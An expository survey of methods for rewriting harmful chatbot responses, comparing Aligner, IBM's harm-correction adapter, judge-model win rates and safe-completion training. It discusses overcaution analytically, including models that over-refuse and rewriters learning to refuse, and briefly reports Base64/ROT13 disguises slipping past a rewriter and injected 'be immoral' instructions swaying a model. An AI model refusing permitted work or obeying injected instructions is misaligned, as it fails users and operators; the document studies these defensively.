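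Alpaca gained the most in harmlessness of the chatbots in the table. It had no safety training, so it had the most to correct. Claude 2 and GPT-4 probably gained for a different reason. Both often refused harmful requests in a sentence, and Aligner added explanations and warnings, which more than tripled the average length of Claude 2's answers. Judges evidently preferred the longer replies, but lengthening a refusal is a different skill from removing harm from an answer. Length can't explain Alpaca's gains, because its answers stayed the same length.

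The paper's abstract gives an average helpfulness gain of 68.9%, but the main text gives 21.9%. The 21.9% figure is the relevant one here because it matches the average for the two sets of harmful prompts in the table, while 68.9% matches the average of an empathy test and a dialogue test. Model size made surprisingly little difference to safety. The average harmlessness gain on the two sets of harmful prompts was 21.6% for the 2-billion-parameter version and 26.0% for the 13-billion-parameter version.

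Ji and colleagues also compared Alpaca-7B corrected by Aligner with Alpaca-7B fine-tuned to give the corrected answers directly, which comes close to isolating the benefit of reading y. Aligner was only 0.4% ahead on harmlessness but 23.1% ahead on helpfulness. One would expect this if any of the training answers can teach safety and reading y mainly helps to preserve its useful content. However, the team's published settings give the directly trained model a learning rate 20 times lower than Aligner's, so that model may have learned less.

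### Separate rewriters for ethics, facts and helpfulness

Aligner makes every kind of correction with one model, whereas Ngweta and colleagues trained three rewriters, called ethical, factuality and helpful. Each rewriter has its own small BERT classifier, called an inspector. They trained each inspector to score the poor responses in the training triples as 0 and the corrected ones as 1. Any response that scores below 0.5 goes to the matching rewriter. The system then runs the inspectors again before deciding whether to use the next rewriter, because one correction may have fixed several problems.

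In the team's simulation, this loop worked when the styles were independent or when improving one improved the other. When the styles conflicted, each rewriter undid the other's changes, and the system ran out of attempts. The real rewriters helped one another, and most of the improvement in all three scores came from the first rewriter applied. But the inspectors learned from the same synthetic data as the rewriters, so their scores may partly reflect Falcon's style of correction.

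GPT-4 then chose between the rewriters' corrected versions of Llama-2-70B responses and three alternatives. The figures are win rates for the rewriter built on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model.

| Alternative | Synthetic test questions | BeaverTails prompts, four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, uncorrected | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Llama-2-70B, corrected by Aligner | 0.65 | 0.39 |

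The new rewriters beat the safety-trained chat model, which is a good result for such cheap data. The comparison with Aligner is more informative. The new rewriters beat Aligner on questions generated in the same way as their training data, but lost to it on BeaverTails in all 12 combinations of chatbot and rewriter that Ngweta and colleagues tested. Aligner may have had its own advantage on BeaverTails, since its training prompts came partly from a related collection. Either way, the choice of training triples seems to have mattered a great deal.

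The factuality rewriter was the weakest of the three. When used alone on Llama-2-70B's responses, the Phi-2 version had a win rate of 0.52 against the uncorrected originals, and the versions built on three other small models all scored below 0.5. Ngweta and colleagues acknowledge that correcting false statements may require more powerful rewriters. The argument for small rewriters doesn't hold for factuality, because a model that hasn't learned the correct answer can't supply it, however good the original response is.

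### How does a rewriter learn to leave safe text alone?

A guard will sometimes send a harmless response to the rewriter, and the best correction is then an exact copy. Training only on harmful responses does not teach the rewriter to do this. Two remedies are Aligner's warm-up and the answers that its team left unchanged in the main dataset. Ngweta and colleagues included a harmless response among the five examples in their ethical prompt. In it, the user asks what colour the sky is, the response is "Blue", and the critique identifies no problem. If Falcon followed that pattern, the inspector's training data would contain the same text labelled both 0 and 1. Campbell and colleagues removed prompts whose answers were all safe, so their system depends mainly on its router to keep safe responses away from the rewriters.

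*A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) tests rewriters as harm detectors, apparently by measuring how much each rewritten response overlaps with the original. A response left largely unchanged would count as judged safe. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores, assuming they are F1, precision, recall and accuracy, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

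| Rewriter | BeaverTails: unsafe responses changed | BeaverTails: safe responses changed | SafeRLHF: unsafe responses changed | SafeRLHF: safe responses changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner | 85% | 31% | 87% | 59% |
| Ngweta and colleagues' ethical rewriter | 99% | nearly 100% | 99% | 98% |

The ethical rewriter changed almost everything it received, so one "nothing wrong" example in five wasn't enough to teach it to leave safe responses alone. Its designers meant it to run behind an inspector, and without one it would reword almost every safe answer. Aligner did much better, which suggests the warm-up worked, but it still altered over half of the safe responses in SafeRLHF. Some of those changes may have been harmless, since a rewrite can have low overlap with the original and still keep its meaning.

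Tasks unrelated to harm also provide evidence that Aligner copies. The 7-billion-parameter version corrected GPT-4's answers to programming, general knowledge and maths questions, and the scores rose by 1.9%, 0.7% and 0.1%. A Llama 2 model of that size would have got many of these questions wrong by itself, so GPT-4's scores would have fallen sharply if Aligner had been answering afresh.

Ji and colleagues also compared Aligner's activations when it copied an answer with those when it corrected one, and reduced the difference to a single direction. Adding more or less of this direction during generation changed how much of the answer Aligner rewrote, almost in proportion. They measured the amount of rewriting by the Levenshtein distance (the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other) divided by the length of the original. In principle, an operator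 could use this direction to control how heavily Aligner edits. The activations also suggest that the model's early layers determine how much to change and later ones produce the correction.

Prompting a strong model doesn't reliably make it leave text alone. *onPanda* (2026) tests how models correct individual tokens in candidate responses. On a score that varies with how readily a model accepts or changes a candidate, GPT-5.5 got 53.4%, GPT-6 17.4% and Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro 9.7%, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at leaving text alone. These results may not apply to safety corrections.

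*Stream Aligner* (2025) describes a rewriter that works one sentence at a time. It takes the prompt, the sentences already approved and the next sentence as input, then either copies that next sentence or replaces it. A fault in the third sentence therefore doesn't require changes to the first two. Users also wait less, because the system can display each sentence as soon as the rewriter finishes it.

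### Training on preferences

Aligner and Stream Aligner learn from pairs of worse and better answers, but their loss only raises the probability of the better one. Preference training also lowers the probability of a specific bad output. The most common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Applied to a rewriter, with a preferred rewrite y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, its loss is

L = −log σ(β [log p(y⁺ | x, y)/p₀(y⁺ | x, y) − log p(y⁻ | x, y)/p₀(y⁻ | x, y)])

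Here σ is the sigmoid function, p₀ is the rewriter before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly the training ties the model to p₀. At the start p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 once y⁺ is about 150 times as likely as it was at the start and y⁻ is about 1/150 as likely.

In the engineering example, y⁺ could be the edit and y⁻ the refusal. Training on this pair would specifically penalise the refusal, which ordinary training on the edit does not do. The same method could penalise a rewrite that changes a safe sentence, or one that removes the insult but leaves the stereotype.

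*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) compares supervised training and DPO on a small safety "patch" for a chat model. Supervised training alone kept the model's answers fluent but made them only slightly safer. DPO alone made the answers safer but worsened the writing. Supervised training followed by DPO produced answers that were both fluent and safe. This is indirect evidence about rewriters, because the patch changes how the model answers rather than rewriting its answers, but the sequence seems worth trying. Campbell and colleagues used only supervised training and left preference training for future work.

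The source of the preferred answers matters too. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small chat model that refused too often and forgot some of what it had learned after it was trained to prefer refusals written by people. These refusals had a high perplexity, meaning that the model gave them a very low probability. Refusals that the model had written itself didn't have these effects. If rewriters behave the same way, the best training edits may be those in the base model's own style, which is a reason against using human edits at this stage, even when they are better written.

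Reinforcement learning lets a model find good corrections by trial and error. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) applies it to a model that reads images and text. The model writes several answers to each prompt. A safe answer receives a reward directly. If an answer is unsafe, the model first writes a reflection and a corrected answer, and these receive the reward. The training method, GRPO, then compares the rewards within the group. With four rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, for example, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely. A rewriter trained this way wouldn't need a written target for every response, but its reward would have to penalize lost information as well as harm. Otherwise the rewriter would soon learn to refuse, because refusing would be the easiest way to score well.

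### Repair by the same model as it writes

A chat model can also interrupt itself. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, built a system called Self-Sanitize for responses that leak private information. It works as follows:

1. A small classifier reads the model's activations at every token and estimates the probability of harm and its type.
2. The system holds back the most recent tokens, so the user sees the text after a short delay.
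3. If the average probability over a window of tokens passes a threshold, the model stops and the system discards the tokens it was holding.
4. The system inserts a repair instruction written for that type of harm.
5. The model continues from the text that the user has already seen.

Step 5 ensures that the repaired response continues from the text already on the screen, but it also prevents the model from correcting that text. In the engineering example, the system would have to catch the harmful sentence before displaying it.

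Only the classifier needs training, since the repair relies on the instruction. Fu and colleagues tested the system with four chat models on three kinds of leak. The average leakage scores were 48.3, 45.0 and 28.8 without the system, and 7.9, 3.0 and 1.7 with it. Scores on ordinary conversation hardly changed. The system increased overhead by only 2% and latency by only 8%.

These numbers give little evidence about the quality of the repairs. The leakage scores depend only on how much private information reached the attacker, so a model that simply stopped responding would have scored at least as well as one that carefully corrected its response. The tests also cover only privacy, where removing a name or an address is often enough, while repairing a response that endorses a stereotype takes more judgement.

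Some developers train the model to recognise and reverse its own unsafe output. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) mentions a preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues built for this purpose. The survey also cites a finding that DPO teaches models to avoid harmful behaviour without removing the ability behind it, which may be one reason to want a correction step even for a model with good safety training.

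### What should the rewriter be told?

Aligner's standard instruction is to edit the answer to make it "more helpful and harmless". It doesn't say what is wrong, so the model has to find the fault before it can fix it. To be more specific, developers can train a rewriter for each harm, as Campbell and colleagues did, and name the harm in the trigger that switches on the adapter. They can also write a different instruction for each harm, as in Self-Sanitize. Or they can add a critique c, which describes the fault, to the input and train with the loss −log p(y′ | x, y, c). Ngweta and colleagues had Falcon write critiques for all their training data but didn't give the critiques to the rewriters.

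The evidence that more instruction improves safety is weak. Ji and colleagues instructed a trained Aligner to prioritise empathy, helpfulness or harmlessness, without further training, and compared the results with those from Aligner without the instruction. On GPT-4's answers, the instruction improved empathy by 17.7% and helpfulness by 21.7%, but harmlessness by only 0.2%. On Llama3-70B-Instruct's answers, harmlessness improved by 2.1%. Perhaps Aligner already removed most of the harm it could detect. Naming a specific harm might work better than asking for harmlessness in general, but they didn't test that.

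Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, got a similar result with a different aim, which was to repair training data containing bad medical advice. Such advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. He instructed a model to rewrite each bad answer so that it was accurate and safe, kept the format and tone, stayed within 25% of the original length, and gave real advice instead of a referral. On a scale where 100 is the worst, the average score for bad advice fell from 81.0 to 1.7. In a separate test on other subjects, Epifano told the rewriter to write as a careful, harm-avoiding assistant. Models trained on those answers misbehaved 0.85 percentage points less than models trained on plain corrections, a difference within the margin he had set in advance for equivalence.

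His instructions are a good template for generating training edits because the limits on length and the ban on referrals both discourage refusals. In another experiment, he asked the rewriter to rephrase bad answers while preserving every claim, but in one answer it strengthened "often considered harmless" to "completely safe". Developers therefore need to check the parts of a response that were supposed to stay the same.

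Repeating a vague instruction also helps somewhat. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked a 7-billion-parameter model to make its own text less toxic. Toxicity fell, then levelled off within six rounds on average. When they inserted an instruction to be immoral at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the model's internal activations immediately shifted towards toxicity, despite the earlier good instructions. This is a security problem for a rewriter, because the harmful response it reads may itself contain instructions.

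### What changes when the rewriter is a LoRA adapter?

The loss and the triples stay the same, but the rewriters use far less memory. Six 7-billion-parameter Aligners, one for each harm type in Campbell and colleagues' system, would need 84 gigabytes. Six rank-32 adapters on the query, key and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B need about 0.23 gigabytes beyond what the chat model uses.

Another difference is that Aligner started from pretrained models, which had to learn the whole task of editing. An adapter has no effect until training begins, so a chat model with an adapter initially behaves like the original chat model given an instruction to revise. It can probably already copy text and follow the instruction, which may make a copying warm-up less necessary.

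This also means the adapter should do better than the instruction alone, which a trained rewriter does not always do. Ji and colleagues compared Aligner, a trained rewriter, with two methods of prompting a chatbot to criticise and revise its own answer. On GPT-4's answers, Aligner improved harmlessness by 26.9%, against 15.3% for the better of the two prompts. On Llama2-13B-Chat's answers, a prompt did better, with 27.4% against 19.5% for Aligner.

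Using the chat model's own weights also helps with factual errors, where the small separate rewriters did worst, because the adapter can draw on whatever the chat model has learned. But if the chat model wrote a false claim because it had learned something false, an adapter on the same model may well repeat it.

A separate rewriter can correct answers from a chatbot whose weights are secret, and it doesn't need retraining when the chatbot changes. Ji and colleagues also stress that retraining a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO takes 11.25 times as many resources as training a 7-billion-parameter Aligner. That comparison assumes the developer would otherwise train every weight of the chatbot. The saving would be much smaller compared with training a LoRA adapter.

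An adapter that corrects only its own base model can train on that model's mistakes. A developer could collect harmful responses from the base model, have people or a stronger model edit them lightly, and add some safe responses unchanged. Ji and colleagues needed eight chatbots to get enough variety, because Aligner had to work with any of them. Campbell and colleagues could have used the simpler approach, but their triples come from public datasets, and Alpaca-7B generated the BeaverTails responses. Their rewriters therefore learned partly from the errors of a model older and much weaker than the ones they are meant to correct.

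## Are the rewritten responses safer, and are they still useful?

In most published tests, judge models pick the rewritten response over the harmful original, often more than 90% of the time. But they usually compare only how harmful the two responses are, so a bare refusal would also do well. There is much less evidence that the rewrites are safe enough to show users or that they keep what was useful in the original.

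### IBM's harm-correction adapter

IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5b Harm Correction LoRA* is an adapter that rewrites harmful responses. It is built on Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, a guard model that IBM made by removing about 30% of a larger guard model's parameters and retraining the rest. The adapter corrects general harm and five specific kinds: social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour and violence.

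The adapter receives the prompt, the response, the definition of the risk, and the guard's verdict and confidence level, followed by a marker for the start of the correction. This input describes the harm the adapter should remove, which Aligner's input does not.

If the guard classifies the response as safe, the adapter outputs an empty string, whereas Aligner would copy the whole response. This saves time, but the application has to show the original response when it receives an empty string. A harmful response that the guard misclassifies as safe also reaches the user unchanged.

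In IBM's example, a user imagines playing a film character who is covering up a crime and asks what they would do if someone noticed. The response recommends killing the witness with a gun or a knife, and the guard flags it for violence with high confidence. IBM publishes the code for this example but not the corrected text. Since the question is about fiction, it's debatable whether the answer needs correcting.

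For the training data, IBM generated more than 180,000 questions related to the harm categories and had a panel of models answer them. A critic model scored how badly each answer violated a written principle for that question. Another model then wrote a new answer to replace each one that violated its principle. IBM doesn't mention telling that model to keep the harmless parts of the original, so the adapter may have learned to write new answers more than to edit existing ones.

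IBM calls the adapter experimental and warns that corrected responses are not guaranteed to be safe. It sensibly suggests running the guard again on the corrected response, but the guard and the rewriter share a base model, so they may miss the same harms. IBM trained and tested its Granite Guardian models only on English.

To test the adapter, IBM had Granite 3.3 8B Base, a model without chat training, answer the test prompts. The adapter corrected the answers three times with different random seeds. Three judge models (Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B) then chose between each original and its correction. The win rates below are averages over the judges and seeds, adjusted for the judges' tendency to favour a response because of its position.

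| IBM's own test data | Win rate | Outside benchmark | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 99.51% | BeaverTails | 94.81% |
| Violence | 97.79% | XSTest responses | 94.46% |
| General harm | 95.32% | SafeRLHF | 92.75% |
| Sexual content | 83.60% | HarmfulQA | 92.54% |
| Profanity | 78.62% | TruthfulQA | 89.97% |
| Unethical behaviour | 74.87% | RewardBench 2 | 87.53% |

The low score for profanity is surprising, because removing swear words should be one of the easiest corrections. It may be low because some of the originals didn't need correcting. For example, if the judges saw nothing wrong with 40% of the originals and chose at random in those cases, but preferred the correction 98% of the time in the rest, the win rate would be 79%. IBM doesn't publish the number of test responses or the results for each seed, so we also don't know how large the random error is.

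### What does a win rate leave out?

A win rate compares each rewrite with the original response, so a high one doesn't mean the rewrites are safe. Suppose a rewriter removes half of the dangerous steps from each of 100 answers. The rewrites could win all 100 comparisons and still all be dangerous.

The harm criterion also doesn't measure how useful a response is. A program that replaced every harmful response with the same polite refusal would probably win nearly every comparison, and IBM doesn't report such a baseline. The original responses are also unusually easy to beat, because they come from a model with no safety training. Responses from a safety-trained chatbot would have fewer and subtler faults to correct.

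In *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues at IBM compared several rewriters, including two general chat models that they simply instructed to correct the response. They used the same three harm judges and, separately, three reward models, which score a response's overall quality. The figures are win rates averaged over original responses from three base models. Granite-aligner is a separate 2-billion-parameter model that detects and corrects harm.

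| Rewriter | BeaverTails, harm judges | BeaverTails, reward models | TruthfulQA, harm judges | TruthfulQA, reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-aligner | 99.6% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted | 98.5% | 93.9% | 95.2% | 75.3% |
| Aligner | 95.0% | 92.9% | 89.0% | 79.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, prompted | 93.0% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 86.3% |
| Ngweta and colleagues' ethical rewriter | 63.3% | 48.4% | 33.2% | 16.7% |

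Llama wins 98.5% of the BeaverTails comparisons with only a prompt, so a high win rate alone doesn't justify training a rewriter. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, the scores depend heavily on the criterion. The harm judges preferred prompted Llama's version 95% of the time, while the reward models preferred it 75% of the time.

One might conclude from these results that the 5-billion-parameter adapter, with 94.81% on BeaverTails, is worse than both granite-aligner and prompted Llama. But IBM averaged the judges' results for the adapter, while Azmat and colleagues took a majority vote. If each judge prefers the correction with probability p and the judges make independent choices, the majority prefers it with probability

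3p² − 2p³

A majority vote of three independent judges would raise a score of 0.948 to 0.992. The judges here aren't independent (two of them are Llama models), so a majority vote might not have raised the adapter's score that much. The published figures aren't enough to tell which of the three rewriters is best.

Granite-aligner also has an advantage in win rate because it corrects only the responses it judges harmful. Azmat and colleagues don't say how they counted the responses it left unchanged. An unchanged response can't win a comparison with itself, so the near-perfect scores make sense only if they excluded those responses. Aligner and the ethical rewriter alter many harmless responses, so their win rates are based on a different and probably harder set of comparisons.

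### Harm that remains after rewriting

The framework by Azmat and colleagues also covers detection, speed, memory use and resistance to attack. On BeaverTails, granite-aligner detected 67% of the harmful responses and flagged about 8% of the safe ones (calculated from its precision, recall and accuracy). It therefore left a third of the harmful responses unchanged, and these presumably didn't affect its 99.6% win rate.

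The team tested safety more directly by using the StrongREJECT benchmark to score the final answers to 313 forbidden requests, from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (most harmful). The "chat version" is the instruction-tuned model from the same family, answering without a rewriter. The last column shows the base model with four examples in its prompt. Its values are averages of the scores for six kinds of harm, because two of the published totals don't match those scores.

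| Base model | No correction | Aligner | Ethical rewriter | Granite-aligner | Chat version | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

All three rewriters reduce harm considerably, but granite-aligner leaves the most behind despite having the best win rates. The ethical rewriter leaves less harm than granite-aligner, even though its win rates are the worst. Missed detections probably explain most of the harm granite-aligner leaves, since it can't correct a response it has classified as safe.

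The ethical rewriter's low scores may be partly due to poor writing, since StrongREJECT also gives unhelpful answers low scores. This may also explain why Mistral's chat version looks less safe than its base model. The chat version is better at answering questions, including forbidden ones, and seems to have had too little safety training to refuse them.

Putting four examples in the prompt made responses safer than granite-aligner did for every base model, and safer than Aligner did for two of the three. This weakens the case for rewriting as a general remedy, since examples need no training and no second model. But the comparison doesn't measure usefulness, so the examples may just have led the models to refuse.

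Azmat and colleagues then disguised the forbidden requests in several ways. With Base64 and ROT13, two simple ways of encoding text, granite-aligner's scores were identical to those without correction in five of six cases. Granite-aligner seems not to have recognised any harm in the encoded exchanges. Averaged over the plain requests and four kinds of attack, the score for Granite 3.3 fell only from 0.35 to 0.27 with granite-aligner, but to 0.08 with Aligner. A rewriter like Aligner has an advantage here because it doesn't need harm to be detected first.

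Granite-aligner was the fastest rewriter and used the least memory. It corrected a batch of 16 Granite answers to BeaverTails prompts in 12 seconds on an A100 GPU, while the other rewriters took 19 to 23 seconds. It used 13 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 to 38 for the others. Most of this advantage comes from its smaller size, since the others have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The team didn't time the 5-billion-parameter adapter.

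### Why do judge models disagree?

A win rate is only as good as the judges. Azmat and colleagues measured how often their judges agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Agreement was low among both the harm judges (alpha of 0.28) and the reward models (0.43). An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement was lowest for granite-aligner and highest for the ethical rewriter. Azmat and colleagues conclude that judges agree more when a response that needs correcting contains harm.

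A simpler explanation for the low alpha is that granite-aligner wins almost every comparison, so alpha would be low unless the judges agreed on the few exceptions. Suppose each judge prefers the original in a random 1% of cases. Any two judges would then agree 98% of the time, but only by chance, so alpha would be about zero. A low alpha therefore doesn't discredit a 99% win rate, but it does mean that the judges don't agree on which rewrites failed, and developers need to find those rewrites.

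Agreement between judges also depends on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge GPT-4o mini's answers to two sets of prompts. One set had 300 prompts about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the other had 56 about overt harms such as violence, self-harm and crime. The results in English follow, with raw agreement in brackets.

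| Question to the judge | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response refuse? | 0.40 (100%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |

The judges agreed on the safety of regulated advice 74% of the time, slightly less than expected by chance given how often each verdict occurred. Claude Haiku marked most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges passed most of them. This is a disagreement about policy, so a majority vote among more judges wouldn't resolve it. The result would depend on which policy most of those judges applied.

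IBM's judges compared pairs of responses instead of scoring single ones, so these figures may not apply to them. Still, judging unethical behaviour, where the adapter had its lowest win rate, depends more on policy than judging violence does. Published agreement figures for each harm would help show whether a low win rate reflects bad corrections or disagreement about the standard.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to reword the regulated-advice answers in ten ways, changing the tone, order, length or confidence while keeping the facts. Gemini gave the same safety verdict to two versions of an answer only 78% of the time. This is a problem for testing rewriters, because a rewriter usually changes the tone along with the content, so a change in the verdict may be due to the tone.

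The researchers read a sample of Gemini's judgements and found that it was better at assessing what a response contained than at detecting what was missing. For example, it accepted a credit-score prediction with no warning. It could therefore easily miss that a rewriter had deleted useful advice.

### Scoring safety and usefulness separately

Judges do better with more specific questions. *Beyond Binary Labels* describes DiagSafe, a system that Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed at Tencent, in which every prompt has its own scoring rubric. The rubrics list 4.5 possible harms on average, with exemptions for acceptable content such as legal facts or general explanations. Eight yes/no questions produce a separate usefulness score from 0 to 3. A bare refusal gets 1, and a direct, accurate answer can get 3.

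The team compared judges' safety verdicts with human labels for 236 responses.

| Judge | Agreement with a general safety prompt | Agreement with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 89.4% |

Hy3 also wrote the rubrics, which may make them easier for it to apply. The gains of 5 and 9 points for the other two judges are better evidence that rubrics help. Agreement between judges also improved. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs ranged from 0.56 to 0.77 with a general prompt and from 0.83 to 0.86 with rubrics.

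Scoring harm and usefulness separately also identifies models that are safe mainly because they refuse, which a win rate based only on harm would miss. GPT-OSS-120B had consistently low rates of unsafe answers, but most of its usefulness scores across 11 kinds of harm were below 1.5. Qwen3.6-27B scored above 2 for usefulness and had an unsafe rate below 15% for most kinds of harm.

Testing a rewriter would require a third score that measures how much of the original response's useful content the rewrite kept. DiagSafe doesn't have one because it scores a single response without comparing it to an earlier draft. For the last section's reply about women engineers, safety items could check whether the rewrite still claims that women lack ability, and preservation items could check whether it still mentions recruitment and the advice about HR. A bare refusal would pass the safety items but fail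 the preservation items.

### Training the model to answer safely

A developer who controls the chatbot can try to prevent harmful responses instead of rewriting them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, while the new method judges the safety of the answer.

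The earlier approach was too sensitive to small changes in wording. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, then refused a slightly reworded request for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give the settings when asked the first question, but it referred the user to manufacturers' data and safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

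Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, it tries out responses and receives the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response can earn h by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. The scores in this table are invented.

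| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General advice without dangerous detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same advice with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The first three rows are in the right order. The fourth shows a weakness of multiplying the scores, because a small violation can raise the combined score if it makes the answer helpful enough. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as helpfulness within strict safety limits, but the formula enforces those limits only if the safety score drops steeply for borderline content.

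To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with refusals and one with safe completions. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

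That last gain is partly a result of the method, since the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and the training rewards alternatives. Someone who wants to hurt people may also have no use for the alternatives. The human evaluation is more convincing. Three to five reviewers compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal or harmful behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's 30% of the time. They also preferred the safe-completion model's overall balance of safety and helpfulness.

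The remaining failures were also less severe. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, but severity also shifted downward in the controlled pair.

### When is each method the best choice?

Refusing makes most sense when the user has stated an intention to hurt someone. OpenAI's policy calls for a refusal in that case even if the information would otherwise be acceptable. A fixed refusal can't reveal part of a dangerous answer, and it takes almost no computation. It can also include an explanation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that keeps the refusal but steers the response towards reasons and constructive alternatives.

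The case for training the chatbot to answer safely is strongest for dual-use requests. Often only a few details of an answer are dangerous, and a well-trained model can leave them out from the start. A rewriter begins with a draft that already contains them, and it runs only if the guard flags them as harmful. The user also has to wait for the guard and the rewriter, a delay that safety training avoids.

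Rewriting works better when the prompt is innocent and most of the answer is good, as in the example about women engineers. It also suits operators who can't retrain their chatbot or who want rules that its developer didn't train it to follow. For example, a children's education company may need to remove profanity that a general-purpose chatbot's policy allows.

None of these studies compares all three methods on the same chatbot and prompts while measuring both safety and usefulness. Azmat and colleagues come closest by comparing rewriters with chat versions, but they measure only the remaining harm. In that test, the chat versions of Llama and Granite were safer than any rewritten output from their base models, while for Mistral the output of every rewriter was far safer than that of the chat version. An operator with a well-trained chatbot therefore has less to gain from a rewriter than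 one with a chatbot like Mistral's.

The methods can also work together. Human reviewers still rated 10% of the safe-completion model's answers unsafe, so a rewriter could still help. But if the remaining harms are milder, they may be harder for a guard to detect. GPT-5 missed more than half of the harms in the Microsoft study, which were mostly mild.

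## How are detection and rewriting joined, and what if a response has several harms?

When each rewriter specialises in one harm, the system must send each harmful response to the right one. In the system Campbell and colleagues published in September 2026, one adapter detects whether a response needs rewriting and selects which of six rewriters should do it. It can select only one, so a response that is both biased and violent goes to a rewriter for one of those harms.

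### One router and six rewriters

The system runs on a single Granite 3.3 model with 2 or 8 billion parameters. The router and the rewriters are all activated LoRA adapters, so they can reuse the KV cache from the model's own answer. Each turn of a conversation works like this:

1. The base model answers the user.
2. The software adds the router's trigger, and the router scores "no harm" and six kinds of harm.
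3. If "no harm" scores highest, the user receives the original answer.
4. Otherwise, the software replaces the router's trigger with the trigger for the highest-scoring harm.
5. The matching rewriter writes a corrected answer, which goes to the user and into the conversation history.

The six kinds of harm are social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, violence and general harm. Campbell and colleagues' definitions keep some of these separate; for example, profanity excludes slurs, and unethical behaviour excludes physical violence. But violence includes self-harm, so the same rewriter has to handle both a threat against a neighbour and encouragement to self-harm, which need very different replies. General harm covers anything "universally harmful" and overlaps with all the others.

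The router's output layer gives one score per class instead of one per word. The router learned its task even with this layer frozen, so Campbell and colleagues trained only the adapter.

### How did they train the router and rewriters?

The training loss is a simple sum:

L = L_router + L_rewriter

L_router is the cross-entropy between the router's scores and the correct class. L_rewriter is the usual loss on the words of the corrected answer. The router's choice of the highest score passes no gradient back, so L_rewriter doesn't train the router. Adding the losses therefore gives each adapter the same gradient as its own loss would. The router still affects the rewriters because it decides which one trains on each example. If it sends a violent response to the profanity rewriter, that rewriter learns from it.

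Some harms are much rarer than others, so the router's loss gives class i the weight

w_i = n / m_i

where m_i is the number of examples in that class and n is the number in the smallest class. Suppose general harm has 5,000 examples and profanity, the smallest class, has 100. Their weights are 0.02 and 1, so both classes have the same total influence. This stops the router from ignoring profanity, but it also favours rare classes when the router is unsure. If a response has a 95% chance of being general harm and a 5% chance of being profanity, the weighted values are 0.019 and 0.05, and a router that minimised this loss perfectly would choose profanity.

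Campbell and colleagues compared three ways to train the system:

- **Trained router:** they train the rewriters first, freeze them, and then train the router.
- **Joint trained router:** they train the rewriters first, then continue training them along with the router.
- **Cold start:** they train everything together from the beginning.

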